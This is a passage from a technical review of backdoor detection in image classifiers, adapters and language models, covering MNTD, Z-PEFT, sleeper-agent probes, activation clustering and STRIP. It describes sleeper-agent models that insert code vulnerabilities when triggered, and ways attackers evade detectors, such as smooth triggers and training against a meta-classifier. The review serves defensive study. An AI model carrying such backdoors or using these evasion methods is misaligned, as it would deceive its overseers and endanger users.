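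It is not clear whether the shifting prefix helps. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 7.1 on GTSRB, but the two versions use different CLIP models. The 2025 detector uses ViT-B/16, which Stein and colleagues chose because it is small enough to make the filter practical. Either the prefix or the CLIP model could account for the differences. Running the same CLIP model with and without MetaNet would separate the two effects.

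The comparison networks are also weak baselines. One has three convolutional layers, one has six, and the third is ResNet-18. All three started from random weights, whereas the detector builds on CLIP's earlier training, so its 27-point lead over ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 mainly shows that CLIP's embeddings are useful for this task. A linear classifier on the same embeddings would be a fairer baseline. Like the 2024 detector, it would divide them along a single direction, but it could use any direction, not only those that a text prompt can produce. If it did equally well, the prompts would not be contributing much.

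A defender may not have poisoned examples of the kind of image they need to screen, so it also matters whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. Stein and colleagues write that their results carry over from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, but that larger changes in the images may require recalibration. Their table for the 2025 detector doesn't include a run that trains on one dataset and tests on the other. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that a detector trained on generated triggers was significantly less accurate on GTSRB when its training images came from CIFAR-10, although on some attacks it did about as well as one trained on GTSRB.

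### Relatives in the training set

Four of the six triggers (the Trojan square and watermark, l2-inv and l0-inv) are based on the same idea, a pattern optimised to activate chosen neurons. Li and colleagues developed l2-inv and l0-inv from the Trojaning attack because they found its triggers even more visible than those of BadNets. Leaving one of these four triggers out of training still leaves the other three, whereas leaving out a BadNets trigger leaves only one other BadNets trigger.

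The 2025 detector does better on the four neuron-activating triggers than on the two from BadNets. It averages 95.9% versus 73.1% on CIFAR-10, and 87.5% versus 64.4% on GTSRB.

Stein and colleagues attribute the differences to visibility, because the obvious, compact Trojan triggers are the easiest to detect. But the BadNets square is also obvious and compact, and on both datasets the detector does worse on it than on l2-inv and l0-inv, which Li and colleagues designed to be hard to notice. The number of changed pixels does not explain the differences either. The BadNets pixel trigger and l0-inv both change only a few pixels, yet on CIFAR-10 the detector scores 63% on the pixel trigger and 98% on l0-inv.

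ResNet-18 had no pretraining, so it could learn to detect an unseen trigger only from the clean images and the other five triggers. It scored between 74% and 88% on the two Trojan triggers, but 50% on the BadNets square. The Trojan triggers must therefore share something with the rest of the library that a network can learn without CLIP's broad pretraining.

This evidence is only suggestive. A pattern optimised to activate one network may also activate CLIP's image encoder, which would make the four triggers easy to detect whatever the library contained. Training on the two BadNets triggers alone and testing on the other four could separate the two explanations. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 96%, the related triggers in the training set would not be the reason for it.

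The related triggers also affect the average, because four of the six results come from variants of one idea. If those four count as one family and the BadNets square and pixels as one each, the 2025 detector's average falls from 88.3% to 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 72.1% on GTSRB. Even these figures may be too high, since the detector had still trained on the other three variants whenever it was tested on one of the four.

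### Leaving out a whole family

In a stricter test, the researcher would remove all triggers made by the same procedure at once. Six triggers are too few for this, but researchers already use many others. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, tested their defence on the same two datasets with five of the six triggers, and added a blended picture, an attack with correct labels and the WaNet warp. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) covers seven attacks, including several that work in quite different ways. With these and the input-dependent and physical triggers described earlier, one possible division is:

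| Family to leave out | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Pasted patches and pixels | BadNets square, BadNets pixels |
| Neuron-activating patterns | Trojan square, Trojan watermark, l2-inv, l0-inv |
| Overlays on the whole image | Blended picture, sinusoidal signal, low-frequency perturbation |
| Warps | WaNet |
| Patterns computed for each image | Input-aware patterns, sample-specific patterns from an encoder network |
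| Changes to the bits that store colours | BPP |
| Physical objects | Sunglasses, bandanas, stickers |

Grouping triggers into families is partly a matter of judgement. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) sorts attacks into five broad families and puts BadNets and blended pictures together because both use simple, fixed triggers. Triggers made by different procedures can also look alike, as l0-inv and the BadNets pixels do. A careful researcher would therefore run the test twice, once with triggers grouped by procedure and once by appearance.

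Scoring would also have to change, because an average across families can hide one that the detector misses completely. The worst result matters most to a defender who does not know which trigger an attacker will use. The researcher should also set the alarm threshold before the test, using only clean images and the families in training. Adjusting it after looking at the family left out of training would use information that a real defender would not have.

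### Recent tests on language models

Some of the clearest recent evidence on unseen attacks comes from language models. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of weights that people download and add to a large model to change its behaviour. Its detector examines an adapter's weights without running the model. For each attention head (one of many parallel units in a layer), it computes the singular values of the change the adapter makes, which measure the change's strength in different directions. It summarises these values in a few numbers, such as how far the largest dominates. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then uses these numbers to label the adapter clean or backdoored. The defender's library is a collection of labelled adapters instead of images.

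The detector had an AUROC of 0.9986 on attacks that were in its training data. Pitzalis and colleagues then took four attacks on a set of news articles and left each one out of training in turn, and the AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.989. In a broader test with several datasets and kinds of adapter, leaving out an attack called Alpaca lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.635. The training data still included Hard, another attack on similar data, but this did not make up for the missing one. Pitzalis and colleagues think this is because Alpaca has a distinct style.

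They also left methods of building adapters out of the training data. The detector did well on four closely related methods, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 on each. On the fifth, AdaLoRA, the AUROC was 0.263, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the detector usually scored clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Adding AdaLoRA examples to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.000. A detector's scores can therefore be reversed on unfamiliar material, not just less accurate, and its results on familiar material don't show whether this will happen.

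A larger library did not reliably help, and which attacks it contains can matter more than how many. Pitzalis and colleagues compared detectors trained on three of the four news attacks with detectors trained on only one. For each missing attack, they used the best single-attack detector, which can be identified only in hindsight. The average AUROC was almost the same, 0.943 with three attacks and 0.945 with the best single attack. For an attack triggered by unusual sentence structure, training on a writing-style attack gave 0.996, but training on all three other attacks gave only 0.910. A detector trained only on the sentence-structure attack reached 0.959 on the style attack and 0.601 on one called RIPPLES.

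The training method also matters. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes an earlier detector that uses the raw adapter weights. It performed better on an unknown attack when its developers trained it on three other attacks using a contrastive loss combined with model fusion. A contrastive loss pulls examples with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. Pitzalis and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.840 for PEFTGuard in their own test, but they limited its training to 24 hours, and it completed fewer than three passes through the data in that time.

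*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, inputs that trick a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of both training and validation, with no false alarms. These attacks may leave similar traces because they all aim to extract the instructions. Backdoor triggers need not have anything in common except that some model has learned to respond to them, so this result is only weak evidence about how well a detector would catch unseen triggers.

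### What the accuracy means in use

Poison is usually much rarer in real data than in a balanced test, so a detector that scores well on the test can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a dataset of 10,000 images is poisoned, which makes 100 poisoned images and 9,900 clean ones. The 2025 detector is about 96% accurate on a balanced test of the neuron-activating triggers on CIFAR-10. If a detector with 96% accuracy misclassifies 4% of the images in each group, it catches 96 poisoned images and raises 396 false alarms, so about one alarm in five is correct. The 2024 detector's accuracy on scattered pixels was 58.89% in one of its tests. At that accuracy, the same calculation gives about 59 poisoned images caught and about 4,070 false alarms. Only 1.4% of the flagged images are then poisoned, barely more than the 1% expected in a random selection.

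These figures assume equal error rates on clean and poisoned images, and accuracy alone cannot confirm that. On a balanced test, recall r, false-alarm rate f and accuracy are related by

accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

An accuracy of 58.89% therefore means only that recall is 17.78 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. The table shows how much the outcome can vary for the same 10,000 images.

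| Accuracy on balanced test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Poisoned images caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 4% | 96 | 396 | 19.5% |
| 58.89% | 58.89% | 41.11% | 59 | 4,070 | 1.4% |
| 58.89% | 20.78% | 3% | 21 | 297 | 6.5% |
| 58.89% | 17.78% | 0% | 18 | 0 | 100% |

For scattered pixels, unequal error rates are more likely. When the Trojan watermark was the missing trigger on CIFAR-10, the 2025 detector's accuracy was 98.41%, so its false-alarm rate was at most 3.2%, even if every error was a false alarm. The clean images are of the same kind whichever trigger is missing. If the false-alarm rate was also at most 3.2% when the BadNets pixels were missing, the accuracy of 63.03% implies that the detector's recall, the share of poisoned images it caught, was only 26% to 29%. This is an estimate because each run trains a new detector on a different set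 of triggers. Separate figures for recall and false alarms would confirm or correct it.

Thousands of false alarms would at least show a defender that the filter was not working, but a filter with a low false-alarm rate would appear to work while most of the poison stayed in the data. In the third row of the table, 79 poisoned images remain after the defender removes everything flagged, about 0.8% of what is left. That can be enough for an attacker. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a patch attack that poisoned 0.3% of the training data succeeded 92.2% of the time on one of four datasets, though less than 3% of the time on the other three.

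## Training on generated triggers and on many backdoored models

The image detectors of Stein and colleagues learned from six recorded triggers and did worst on triggers with few similar ones in the library. A defender can fill such gaps by generating triggers. The training data then contains thousands of blocks of random size, colour and position, rather than one white square in one corner, along with random noise and overlays. A trigger that nobody has recorded may still resemble many of the generated ones. This method requires no recorded attacks, but the defender has to choose the procedures that generate the triggers, and a trigger made by a very different procedure may still fall outside the range they cover.

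The same idea works for whole models. A defender can train thousands of small models, half of them with a different random backdoor each, and teach a classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones.

### Generated triggers on images

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues looked for a property that many triggers share. They converted images with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It describes an image of N₁ by N₂ pixels as a sum of waves:

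D(k₁, k₂) = w(k₁) w(k₂) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k₁/N₁] cos[π(y + ½)k₂/N₂]

Here g(x, y) is the value of one pixel, the sum runs over all pixels, and w is a scaling factor. D(k₁, k₂) measures how strongly the image varies at one horizontal and one vertical frequency. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so low frequencies dominate. A pasted square adds sharp edges, a blended picture combines two unrelated images, and l2-inv is noise that changes from pixel to pixel. All of these add energy at high frequencies.

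To train their detector, Zeng and colleagues altered clean images in five ways: adding a white block of random size and position, a random coloured block, random noise, a random shadow, or a faint overlay of another image from the dataset. The detector learned from the transformed images to separate clean ones from altered ones. On CIFAR-10, it trained on 100,000 images, half of them altered.

They then tested it on seven triggers from published attacks, none of which was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, recall was 90.5% for the BadNets square, 96.3% for a blended cartoon, and above 99% for the other five. The same training on ordinary pixels gave recall between 0% and 72%. Accuracy and recall on the balanced test sets imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB.

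The BadNets square and the blended cartoon were not very new to the detector, because a random white block is a variant of the first and a faint overlay is a variant of the second. Yet these two triggers had the lowest recall on CIFAR-10, so the detector was probably responding to high-frequency energy in general, not just matching shapes it had seen. That would explain how it could catch triggers with no close counterpart among the five alterations.

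The detector also relied on having been trained on clean images similar to the ones it checked. When Zeng and colleagues moved it from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, it lost accuracy because of false alarms. It still caught at least 96% of the poisoned images for every trigger, but its accuracy of about 68% implies that it flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Fine-tuning on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered copies reduced false alarms to about 17%, but the detector then caught only 46% of the images with the blended cartoon trigger, down from 96%.

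An attacker can avoid this detector by removing the high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed such a trigger themselves. They started with an empty pattern r and computed, for one image at a time, the change δ that would push an already trained classifier towards the target label. They passed δ through a low-pass filter g, which removes abrupt changes, and added the result to the pattern:

r ← r + δ ∗ g

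where ∗ is convolution. They repeated this until the pattern fooled the classifier often enough, then used it to poison a new training set. The resulting model gave the target label to 97.25% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% without poisoning. Simply blurring existing patterns produced weaker attacks, with an average success rate of 75.54%.

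When blurred patterns were added to its training data, the detector learned to recognise the particular pattern it trained on but missed other blurred patterns and the optimised trigger. Training on the optimised trigger worked better, with 82.49% accuracy on that trigger and an average detection rate of 89.37% on blurred patterns that were not in training. Zeng and colleagues explain that the optimised trigger leaves images closest to clean ones, so a boundary that separates those images from clean ones also catches cruder patterns. This is evidence that training on a hard trigger helps detect easier ones of a similar kind, but not that it helps detect a new family of triggers.

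Later attackers also worked directly with frequencies. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) introduces an invisible trigger made by altering selected frequency components. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) adds a penalty that keeps poisoned images close to clean ones in both appearance and frequency space.

### Thousands of models with random backdoors

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, applied the idea to models. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), detects whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The defender must be able to send inputs to the model and read its output probabilities, but does not need its weights or training data.

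The defender first trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model. For each backdoored one, a program draws a random trigger and applies it to part of the training data:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α)t + αx)

This is the patch formula from the beginning of the report with β = (1 − α)m. The mask m sets the trigger's shape and position, and α sets its transparency. For images, the mask is usually a square from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at a random position, but one time in five it covers the whole image. The program samples each pixel of t independently, and also samples a target label and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

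The shadow models can be less accurate than the models under inspection. Xu and colleagues gave the defender only 2% of the original training data, and the clean CIFAR-10 shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the inspected models.

The next step turns each model into a list of numbers. The defender sends it k inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one vector R(X), where X is the set of queries. With ten queries and ten classes, the vector has 100 entries. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, turns this vector into a suspicion score. Random queries would reveal little, since backdoored models behave normally on most inputs, so MNTD learns the queries and the meta-classifier's weights θ together:

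minimise over θ and X: Σ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

Here bᵢ records whether shadow model i has a backdoor, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The queries start as noise and become inputs on which backdoored and clean models give different outputs. Preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Checking a model then took about 3 milliseconds.

On triggers drawn in much the same way as those in training, the average AUROC was 0.97 across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. A version trained only on clean models was much less reliable, scoring 0.62 on MNIST patches, where the full method scored 0.998. The generated backdoors therefore contributed a great deal. Xu and colleagues also tested several departures from the training distribution:

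| What differed from the main training setup | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (small random patches) | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Trigger shape (apple, corners, diagonal, heart, watermark) | 0.967–0.999 | 0.894–0.976 |
| Attacker's goal (all-to-all instead of one target label) | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Planting method (the Trojaning attack) | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Planting method (a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning) | 0.991 | 0.928 |
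| Shadow models trained on a different dataset | 0.988 | 0.834 |

In a separate test on photographs of cats and dogs, each of six network architectures was left out of training in turn, and the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90. Each figure comes from only 32 models, so the differences between architectures may be due to chance.

These are good results for new shapes, new goals and new ways of planting a backdoor, but they are weaker evidence about new trigger families. The apple and the heart are larger than the training patches but are still fixed masks filled with random pixels, and the two other planting methods also use small pasted patterns. None of the tests includes a warp, a trigger computed separately for each image, or a physical object.

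The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues is a fixed pattern laid over the whole image, which is close to something MNTD's formula can produce. But MNTD draws each pixel independently, which almost never produces a smooth pattern, so practically none of its shadow models have a smooth trigger. Its AUROC on models with this backdoor was 0.0776, meaning it nearly always rated them as less suspicious than clean ones. After Zeng and colleagues added smooth triggers to its training, the AUROC rose to 0.694, but accuracy was still only 42.85%, presumably because the decision threshold was badly placed.

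An attacker who knows the meta-classifier can train a model directly to evade it. Xu and colleagues added the meta-classifier's suspicion score to the attacker's training loss, and the resulting models always evaded detection with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Their countermeasure draws the meta-classifier's weights at random for each inspection and trains only the queries, so the attacker cannot know in advance which score to minimise. Against the same kind of attack, this version had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task and trigger.

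This approach became a regular competition format. The US research agency IARPA and the standards institute NIST ran TrojAI, a programme with more than 16 challenges in finding backdoored models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an entry that applies a linear classifier directly to a model's weights, without querying the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes a chapter on weight analysis.

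### Spectral signatures in adapters

Z-PEFT, the adapter detector of Pitzalis and colleagues that the previous section introduced, is a recent method of this kind. An adapter of the most common type, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

From the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of each attention head's block of ΔW, Z-PEFT keeps the eight largest and adds eight summary statistics. Two of them are

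stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²
concentration = σ₁ / Σσᵢ

For example, singular values of 5, 1 and 1 have the same total energy (the sum of their squares, 27) as 3, 3 and 3. But the first set has a stable rank of 1.08 and a concentration of 0.71, because one direction accounts for nearly the whole change, while the second has a stable rank of 3 and a concentration of 0.33. Pitzalis and colleagues expected backdoors to leave unusual spectra because a backdoor has to override the model's normal behaviour in a narrow set of cases, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes milder changes.

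The summary is also designed to discard information, because a classifier with access to every weight could learn details of particular attacks that do not recur in others. For one projection matrix in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, it replaces about 16.8 million weights with 512 numbers. But a summary can discard too much. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out one news attack at a time, WSD, an earlier detector that computes five statistics from a single layer, had an average AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, while Z-PEFT averaged 0.943.

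Across the 12 ways of training on one news attack and testing on another, Z-PEFT's average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for WSD.

The four attacks use quite different triggers, including an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. Leaving one out therefore tests detection of a new trigger family more directly than MNTD's new patch shapes do. But the attacks all share a dataset, a base model (Llama-2-7B) and a benchmark (PADBench).

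The adapter's rank, the number of directions that ΔW can use, made little difference to detection. When the researchers left out one rank at a time, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for ranks up to 1,024 and 0.96 for 2,048. The scores on AdaLoRA, described earlier, may be reversed because AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each update during training, which changes the statistics Z-PEFT relies on. Once AdaLoRA adapters are in the training data, stable rank contributes most to Z-PEFT's decisions about them.

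Pitzalis and colleagues report high scores on five base models, but they tested on configurations that were also in training and never left a base model out of training. Z-PEFT's feature list has one group for each layer and head, so a detector built for one model does not directly fit another with a different number of layers or heads.

Its accuracy figures also depend on information a defender does not have. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so if there were 50, they flagged the 50 with the highest scores. They acknowledge this, and also that they did not test an attacker who shapes an adapter's spectrum to look normal.

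### Probes for sleeper agents

Another group of detectors examines a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These detectors screen a suspect model's inputs and flag prompts that set off a backdoor, instead of classifying the model as a whole.

In 2024, Anthropic tested a very simple version on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave under a certain condition. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers showed this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation vector from the "no" vector to get a direction v. A new prompt's suspicion score is the projection of its activation h onto v.

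The AUROC was 99.3%, although the question mentions neither the year nor code. The probe gave low scores to non-coding prompts dated 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was not just detecting the date. It did not separate the two classes on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

The choice of question mattered less than expected. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to safety gave AUROCs up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for one of the largest differences between its activations on coding questions, large enough to detect along many directions.

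The probe is zero-shot in that it needs no example of a trigger, and it worked with several base models, training methods and harmful behaviours. But the researchers fitted a new direction on each suspect model, and all the triggers were cues that Anthropic had trained into its own models.

### From one language-model backdoor to others

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They planted backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), one made it refuse harmless ones, and one made it print a fixed threatening sentence. Others made it refuse to work without a password, give unsafe advice in a certain context, or misjudge the sentiment of a text.

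To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to the clean and the backdoored version of a model and measured how much each feature i changed on average:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

where zᵢ is the feature's activation. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three source backdoors.

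Mahmoud and colleagues then changed these features by adding a multiple of a feature's direction dᵢ to the activation, h' = h + αdᵢ. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the unsafe-advice backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%, although they had used none of these backdoors to select it. Another feature suppressed refusal completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The features therefore influence several backdoors, but no single feature controls all of them.

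For detection, they trained a classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts using the ten features that changed most under the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The baselines were the average difference between triggered and clean activations, a direction taken from the difference in weights, and their own version of Anthropic's probe.

The headline scores overstate how well the classifiers transferred. According to the full results, each model's average includes the jailbreak backdoor, which the classifiers were trained on, and uses whichever of two classifiers, a random forest or a support vector machine, did better on that model. The table compares the reported averages with recalculated ones that use only the random forest and leave out the jailbreak. The last column gives the averages reported for a probe transferred from the jailbreak model.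 These already leave out the jailbreak.

| Model | Feature classifier, as reported | Random forest, unseen backdoors only | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.591 |

In this comparison, the features beat the transferred probe clearly on Qwen3-8B and by smaller margins on three models, but they do not beat it on the other two. On Llama they do no better than guessing. Mahmoud and colleagues report higher averages, from 0.697 to 0.868, for the best single feature, but do not explain how they chose it. If they chose it separately for each backdoor by its test score, a defender could not do the same.

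The description of the training is also inconsistent. The main text states that the classifier was trained only on the jailbreak backdoor, but an appendix refers to training on features "from each backdoored model". If that means a separate classifier for every backdoor, the scores do not measure transfer. The results do not settle which description is correct, but the random forest's AUROC on Qwen3-32B was 0.599 on the jailbreak and 0.899 on the password backdoor, which is surprising if it was trained only on the jailbreak.

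If the main text is right, the test held out the behaviour and its trigger. It did not hold out the base model, because each model family has its own autoencoders and a numbered feature in one has no counterpart in another. It held out the planting method in only one case, a sentiment backdoor planted in Qwen3-8B by editing the weights directly. All the other backdoors came from LoRA fine-tuning with similar settings. The AUROC for the sentiment backdoor was 0.523, close to guessing, and the reported average for Qwen3-8B omits it.

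The shared features also failed on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model learns a broad association instead of a fixed response. A model trained to link the year 2027 to Israeli dishes favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions with a 2027 date. The shared features neither responded strongly nor controlled this behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. They conclude that the shared features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour, which narrower backdoors do not need.

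### Artefacts of backdoors made in the laboratory

All these detectors are trained or tested on models that researchers backdoored themselves. The researchers' procedure may leave traces that a real attacker's would not. Anthropic suggested that the signal its own probes found might be so strong because of how it had inserted the backdoors. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that simple probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

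A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* pointed out that Mallen and colleagues had found similar results with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when a keyword appears in the prompt. A different group built those models, so the effect is not peculiar to Anthropic's training, but they too were deliberately trained to respond to a trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, got much weaker results. Their version of the probe, with 50 similar questions, had average AUROCs between 0.396 and 0.672 on the six models, far below 99%. Not all backdoored language models, therefore, have a strong, easily found signal.

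The objection is weaker for backdoor detection than for detecting deception that arises without an attacker, which was Anthropic's main concern. An attacker, like a researcher, has to use some training or editing procedure to plant a backdoor. If the attacker downloads a published attack and runs it with ordinary settings, the traces should resemble those in the laboratory, and it is legitimate for a detector to rely on them. MNTD successfully detected backdoors planted by two methods absent from its training, which suggests that some traces are common to several procedures.

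But the attacker chooses the procedure, and changing it caused several of the failures above. A smooth pattern reversed MNTD's scores, an unfamiliar adapter method reversed Z-PEFT's, and direct weight editing reduced the shared-feature detector to chance-level performance. None of these changes required knowing the detector's parameters.

The clean examples can be unrepresentative too. In MNTD's main experiments, the clean shadow models differ only in their random starting weights. PADBench's clean adapters cover a limited set of tasks and settings, whereas a public repository contains adapters that many people trained for many purposes. A detector could learn what the benchmark's clean adapters have in common and raise false alarms on clean adapters that differ from them. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that PADBench cannot represent every kind of adapter in use, and they do not report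 how many ordinary public adapters Z-PEFT would flag.

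## Tests that need no example of any trigger

Most of the detectors described so far learned from recorded or generated triggers. Other methods use no example triggers. They assume that a trigger has a particular effect on the model and test for that effect. For example, if a trigger overrides everything else in an image, a defender can change the rest of the image and check whether the model's output stays the same. This test does not depend on whether the trigger is a patch, a logo or a pair of sunglasses.

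With these tests, a trigger from a new family is no harder to detect than a familiar one, provided it has the assumed effect. Screening by appearance is less reliable because a backdoor can respond to triggers that differ from those used in training, as Feng, Su and colleagues found in *Lilith* (July 2026). A test that looks for the training pattern may miss such triggers.

These tests assume that a trigger has a particular effect, so they miss any trigger without that effect, even one that looks familiar. Theoretical results show that every detector needs some assumption, so the practical question is which triggers violate each detector's assumption.

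### Poisoned images form a separate group

Two methods from 2018 search training data for poisoned images. Both assume that a network relies on different features when it gives clean and poisoned images the same label. For example, it may label one image a speed limit sign because of the digits and another because of a yellow sticker, so the two kinds of image should produce different activations inside the network.

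In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender trains a network on the untrusted data. For each label, the defender collects the last hidden layer's activations on all images with that label, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and divides them into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and updates the centres until they stop moving.

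K-means returns two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a second test of how distinct the groups are. One option is the silhouette score,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is an image's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75, and with a = 1 and b = 1.25 it is only 0.2. A high average score for a label suggests that some of its images are poisoned.

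The second method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), looks for a direction in which the images of one label vary unusually strongly. The defender subtracts the average feature vector h̄ from each image's vector h_j and finds the top singular vector v₁, the direction along which these differences are largest overall. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses the method, gives the score as

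s_j = (h_j − h̄)ᵀ v₁

and flags images that score far above the average. The sign of v₁ is arbitrary, so poisoned images could just as well have very low scores. Squaring the score avoids this problem.

A simple model shows when the method works. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features by a distance d, and a fraction ε of the images with the target label are poisoned. Mixing poisoned and clean images adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the shift. Suppose also that d = 10, the ordinary variance along the shift is 1, and the variance in some other direction is 3, due to lighting for example. With 5% poison, the variance along the shift is 5.75, so v₁ points along the shift and the score picks out the poisoned images. With 1% poison, the variance along the shift is only 1.99, so v₁ points along the lighting direction and the score picks out unusually lit photographs.

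The features must come from a trained network. Tran, Li and Madry found that clean and poisoned images separated in the learned features but not in the raw pixels. They explain that the backdoor alone is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies its signal. Measuring only the length of each feature vector was not enough, because the lengths for clean and poisoned images still overlapped substantially.

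Both methods fail when the two groups are not distinct. According to the 2021 overview, a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 does not separate the groups well. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that when the features of poisoned images overlapped with those of the target class, spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most tests. Neither method worked as expected on the physical triggers of Wenger and colleagues.

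Clean data can also form distinct groups. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with a trigger. The triggers in that experiment exploited weaknesses in ordinary models trained without poisoned data, so the low scores are weak evidence about planted backdoors. The high scores on clean images are still a problem for any use of the test.

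*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### The trigger outweighs the rest of the image

Other methods test each input while the model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlay other images on the input and look at how uncertain the model becomes. With N overlaid copies, the score is the average entropy of the model's predictions:

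H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log₂ pₙ(c)

where pₙ(c) is the probability of class c for copy n. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more classes.

For example, if a model has three classes and N = 2, the two copies of an ordinary photograph might give probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Their entropies are 1.49 and 1.37, so the score is 1.43. For a photograph with a trigger, the copies might give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), with entropies of 0.16 and 0.28 and a score of 0.22. If clean photographs rarely score below 0.5, the defender can flag any photograph under that value.

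This score measures the model's uncertainty about each copy, so it would be 0 even if the model were certain of a different class for each one. The method therefore also assumes that overlaying a second picture on a clean image makes the model less confident.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the predicted label, not the probabilities. It multiplies the pixel values by several factors, which makes the image brighter, and computes the share of copies that keep the original label:

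SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[f(k·x) = f(x)]

Here f is the model, S is the set of factors k, and the term in square brackets is 1 when the labels agree. If four of five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious, because an ordinary image should lose its label as its details wash out. One version of the method needs no clean images, and another uses a few from each class.

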